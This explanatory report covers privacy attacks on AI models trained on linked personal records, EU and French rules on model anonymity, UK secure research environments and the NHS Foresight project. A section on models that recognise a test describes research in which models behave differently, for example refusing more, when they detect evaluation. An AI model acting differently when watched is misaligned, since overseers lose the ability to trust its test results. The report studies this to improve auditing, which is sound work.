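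Persistent questioning can also produce false discoveries. One tool in *AuditBench* altered the models' activations to make them more honest. Their outputs often described faults the models did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3% as it followed these false leads. Even the accurate profiles that Chen's agent produced contained about seven false facts per person. The housing office should count the confident false answers its questioners collect and protect them as carefully as the true ones.

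### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. The paper treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it separately. A model might therefore change its answer because it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning.

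*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one study it reviews, Kimi K2.5 refused more requests when it recognised a test. In another, models trained on documents about the design of evaluations behaved more safely on tests without ever mentioning them. A housing model that did the same might refuse the red team's questions but answer a stranger's.

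The housing office can reduce this risk by keeping descriptions of its tests out of the training data and making the questions resemble ordinary enquiries. It could also look inside the model for signs that the model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, and puts the two options in both orders in case the oracle favours one position. Recognising a test should have less effect on the earlier comparison of probabilities for different flats on Mill Lane, because that comparison doesn't require the model to agree to answer.

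## What must be shown before a model is released?

Somebody has to decide whether the test results are good enough to justify releasing the model. European regulators have listed attacks that the evidence should cover, but they have not set a numerical limit on the risk. Their lists also don't include a test for facts that a model can infer only by combining sources.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

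The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. If the housing office's model counts as anonymous, the office can share it without meeting the GDPR's conditions for sharing tenants' data. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous.

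The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024*, which it adopted that December. Some models can never qualify, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice. For most others, regulators have to decide case by case. The model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that:

- someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by methods that only sometimes succeed
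- someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The test applies to every person, so a model with a good average result would still fail if it exposed even a few patients, like those Knolle and colleagues found.

Regulators also have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify people. They must take into account other information an attacker might have, and the time and money it would take to get more. If a violent former partner could obtain the list of funded flats, the housing office has to assume he will check it for any address the model gives him.

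The EDPB suggests testing against attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration, repetition of training data, reconstruction of training records, and model inversion, which works backwards from a model's output as the warfarin attack did. Passing these tests is not evidence that a model would resist other attacks. Ideally, the developer's documents should include the results of each test, who ran it, when, how and how thoroughly.

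An attribute inference test might show that a model reveals that Marta lives in a refuge, but not whether it repeated a note or combined information from two files. The difference may not matter to a regulator, since the model discloses her situation either way. But a developer who tests only for facts written in the records would miss facts that have to be inferred from several of them.

A developer that cannot show its model is anonymous may breach its duty to demonstrate compliance. But if the model is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to its use, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. This gives a developer with doubtful training data a strong incentive to claim anonymity, and weak tests would make that claim easier to support.

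### How small is "insignificant"?

The Board gave no number for "insignificant", but cited two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, including *Breyer* (2016). In *Breyer*, the court reasoned that the risk is insignificant if identifying someone is illegal, or practically impossible because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. What counts as disproportionate changes with technology. The search agent that Chen and colleagues built could profile a person for less than $3.

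A percentage limit on the risk to each person would not be enough either. At a risk of one in a million, a model trained on 57 million people would expose about 57 of them. The regulator would also have to specify how many attempts the attacker gets, because the chance of success grows with each one.

It is also unclear how the test applies to population inference. The Board wants evidence that the model's outputs do not relate to the people whose data trained it. Under a literal reading, a model could fail for guessing Marta's housing from other tenants' records, even if it would have made the same guess without her records in the training data. A correct guess about a tenant left out of training would not count against the model.

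In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that data whose names have been replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because some holders may have no reasonable way to identify the people. The case, between the EU's data protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, did not concern AI. By the same reasoning, though, a model trained on coded hospital records might be personal data for the hospital, which can match codes to names, and anonymous for a company that can't. If the company later acquired a file that let it recognise patients, the model would no longer be anonymous for the company.

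### The French procedure

France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the Board's opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for warning signs that the model may have memorised personal data. They include:

- names, addresses or exact birth dates in the training data
- rare records, and exact or approximate duplicates
- a model with many parameters for the amount of data
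- overfitting, or training without differential privacy
- fine-tuning on personal data

One warning sign can be enough to require attack tests. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that their data was used. The absence of warning signs does not prove that a model is safe, and the CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need attack tests.

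The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on coded medical reports, and simple questions extract personal data from the web text used in the model's original training. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. That separate measurement may justify different safeguards for the reports.

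If an attack on a model trained on linked data extracts addresses from the housing file, the office could need to assume that everything in the grants file is exposed too, or test that file separately. But the procedure does not call for training models on different selections of the files, so it would not measure the joint gain from linking them. The CNIL's list of attacks also doesn't name attribute inference, although it includes model inversion, which overlaps with it.

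If an attack later succeeds on a model that the developer considered anonymous, the developer must consider whether a data breach has occurred. It must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. In serious cases, the CNIL may order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. But a developer that tested properly, documented its work and responded well may not be liable if an unforeseeable advance made the attack possible.

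Many organisations lack the skills to run these attacks. In *PANAME* (2025), the CNIL announced a project with France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit called PEReN and a publicly funded research project to build a tool for them. The tool, a software library, tests models for extraction and re-identification. In March 2026, the partners published *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026), inviting organisations to try it. The CNIL's guidance sets no numerical pass mark, so users will still have to judge whether a result is good enough. To look for facts that neither file reveals alone, they could run the same tests on models trained on each file separately and on a model trained on both.

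### Models leaving secure research environments

In Britain, researchers often analyse confidential records inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that only approved people can use. Staff check tables and charts before releasing them, for example by looking for groups so small that a figure could identify one person. A trained model is much harder to check. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* says that the risk is qualitatively different from that of ordinary statistics and that checking models is a job for specialists.

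*SACRO-ML*, open-source software developed by British researchers, helps check models for leaks before release. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced it under its earlier name, AI-SDC. One part checks the training settings for choices that make leaks more likely. The other runs attacks on the trained model, including membership inference and attribute inference.

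Later work on the software, described in a SACRO technical report, added attacks based on the traditional checks for tables. For instance, a decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and if only one patient reaches a particular endpoint, that endpoint reveals as much as a table cell with a count of one. The project also built a viewer that shows staff each output beside an automatic risk report, but a person still has to weigh the risk.

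These attacks examine one model at a time, so to look for facts that only the combined sources reveal, staff would again need versions of the model trained on each file separately. Training those versions is easier with the small models common in medical statistics than with a large language model.

Staff also need to plan such comparisons before training starts. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* therefore start with the period before a project begins. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, sets out a six-phase framework that also starts at the design stage.

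The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines in 2025 for evaluating claims of differential privacy. They help a buyer or data custodian judge a promised privacy limit, including what epsilon means, whose data the limit protects and whether the software might fail to enforce it. They do not set a required epsilon or provide attacks to run on a model. For linked records, the most useful question in them is whether the limit covers one record or everything about a person.

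### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

The largest British test of these ideas is Foresight, which researchers at University College London and King's College London trained to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people in England. The data contained over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, such as hospital admissions, diagnoses, vaccinations and medicines.

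The researchers have given different figures for the size of the data. Their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list eight datasets and about 8 billion events, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes linked records of 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The figures may refer to different versions of the data.

The main protections were de-identification and restricted access. The data and the model had to stay inside NHS England's secure environment, where only approved researchers could use them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing but could not see the data or the model. Patients had limited control. ZME Science reports that an opt-out from sharing GP records did not cover hospital visits or vaccination records.

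Much less is public about privacy testing. According to the news site DESIblitz, the researchers had not tested whether Foresight memorised its training data. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, called protecting patients in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and argued that such models should stay under strict NHS control.

In June 2025, NHS England agreed to pause the AI project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*. The pause followed objections to how GP data was being used, not a failed privacy test. The training data included GP records that the NHS had collected for pandemic planning and research, as Patient Safety Learning (2025) notes in its summary of a news report. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners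 said they had not known that an AI project was using the records. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The Royal College (2025) was concerned that the project had gone beyond the purpose for which GPs had shared the data.

The researchers posted a preprint about Foresight in August 2026. In a passage quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, they write that they had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full training data. They had also predicted outcomes related to Covid-19 and measured the accuracy of those predictions. But they had not yet asked to take the results out of the secure environment, which would have required a disclosure check. The preprint therefore doesn't report how well the model performed.

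### Checking the criticism of Foresight

medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, makes several accusations against the project and Health Data Research UK, the institute that arranged its access to the data. The official documents support some of them better than others.

The best-supported criticism is that the publicity claimed more than the evidence showed. NHS England's page describes Foresight as still in development but also says that it "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although no results had passed a disclosure check when the project stopped. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* was more careful, reporting that researchers thought early interventions based on the model might save lives.

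medConfidential also accuses the project of ignoring the rule that the data were for Covid-19 research only. It reports that the publicity barely mentioned this limit until after the complaints. The researchers' 2025 slides do state the limit, and the outcomes they tested were related to Covid-19. NHS England lists uses beyond Covid-19 as a future aim. What remains in dispute is whether training a general model of medical histories was itself Covid-19 research, which the documents do not settle.

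NHS England says the project went through "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public. medConfidential objects that the project never went to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data. Both could be true, because another body may have approved the project. medConfidential quotes the group's later advice on other projects that used the data, including a recommendation to be open about the creation of any models.

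The regulator's conclusions are harder to check. According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was legally responsible for the data, which removed the basis for the complaint. The ICO's log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of the information when asked for its letters to and from NHS England about Foresight.

medConfidential's most relevant point for the mosaic effect concerns the links themselves. Once someone recognises a single unusual event in a patient's linked record, they can find the rest of that patient's history. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it argues that researchers should test models inside the secure environment and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That would avoid releasing a model that might contain patients' data, but it would also prevent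 hospitals elsewhere from using the model directly.

If the project resumes, the researchers would learn little from a membership test, because nearly everyone in England is in the data. They would learn more by repeating Stibbe and colleagues' comparison of predicted diagnoses for patients inside and outside the training data. To look for facts that no single source reveals, they could also train versions of the model without one of the datasets, though perhaps only on a sample because of the cost. The attack success rates would need a disclosure check before publication, like any other result.

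The researchers also hope to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans, and that version would need its own tests.

### What developers publish about their models

Public reports on general-purpose models contain much less than the Board asks for. The extraction tests in Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, for example, cover only one of the attacks the Board lists. They do not show whether an attacker could detect that a person was in the training data, or infer something about that person from several documents.

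A more useful report would state how many people the tests covered, how many attempts each attack made, what the attacker already knew and the highest risk found for any one person. To test for facts that no single source reveals, the developer could split the details of invented people across sources in the training data, then publish how often the model combined them. The developer could report all of this without releasing anyone's real data.

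### How the form of release changes the tests

The Board accepts that regulators may require different tests for a public model and for one that only employees can use. Restricting access reduces the risk, but the CNIL warns that it does not by itself make a model anonymous.

| Form of release | What an attacker can do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run unlimited prompts, read the model's internal activity and train it further | Extraction over many attempts, membership inference with a reference model, and recall after further training |
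| Query access | Send the questions the operator allows | The whole system, including its filters, query limits and search tools |
| Secure environment only | Misuse approved access, or study whatever leaves | Every output that leaves, and what users can learn beyond the records they may see |

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it can't rely on filters, and other people can change the model. *AI: the CNIL updates its traceability tool for open-weights AI models* (2026) describes how people fine-tune these models on new data or merge them with others, then release the results. For example, the housing office could release a model trained only on its own file, and someone else could fine-tune it on the list of funded flats. The new model might reveal who lives in a refuge, even though the office's original could not. The office therefore needs to test whether its model gives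 out addresses, even if it never trained the model on the list of funded flats.

When users can only query a model through a system, the CNIL accepts that filters and limits on questions might take the use of that system outside the GDPR even if the model itself is not anonymous, but only if attack tests on the whole system support this. The tester should also check whether users can steal the model through the system, since a stolen copy has no filters or limits.

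Inside a secure environment, an approved researcher may already have access to the records, so the model may reveal little new to them. The risk is greater if some users are allowed to see only one of the linked files, because the model could give them information from the others. The risk also grows if hospitals start using the model. According to medConfidential, the Foresight preprint calls for a way to use models in real time. Doctors could then query the model without access to the 57 million records it was trained on, and the NHS would need to test it again for that use.
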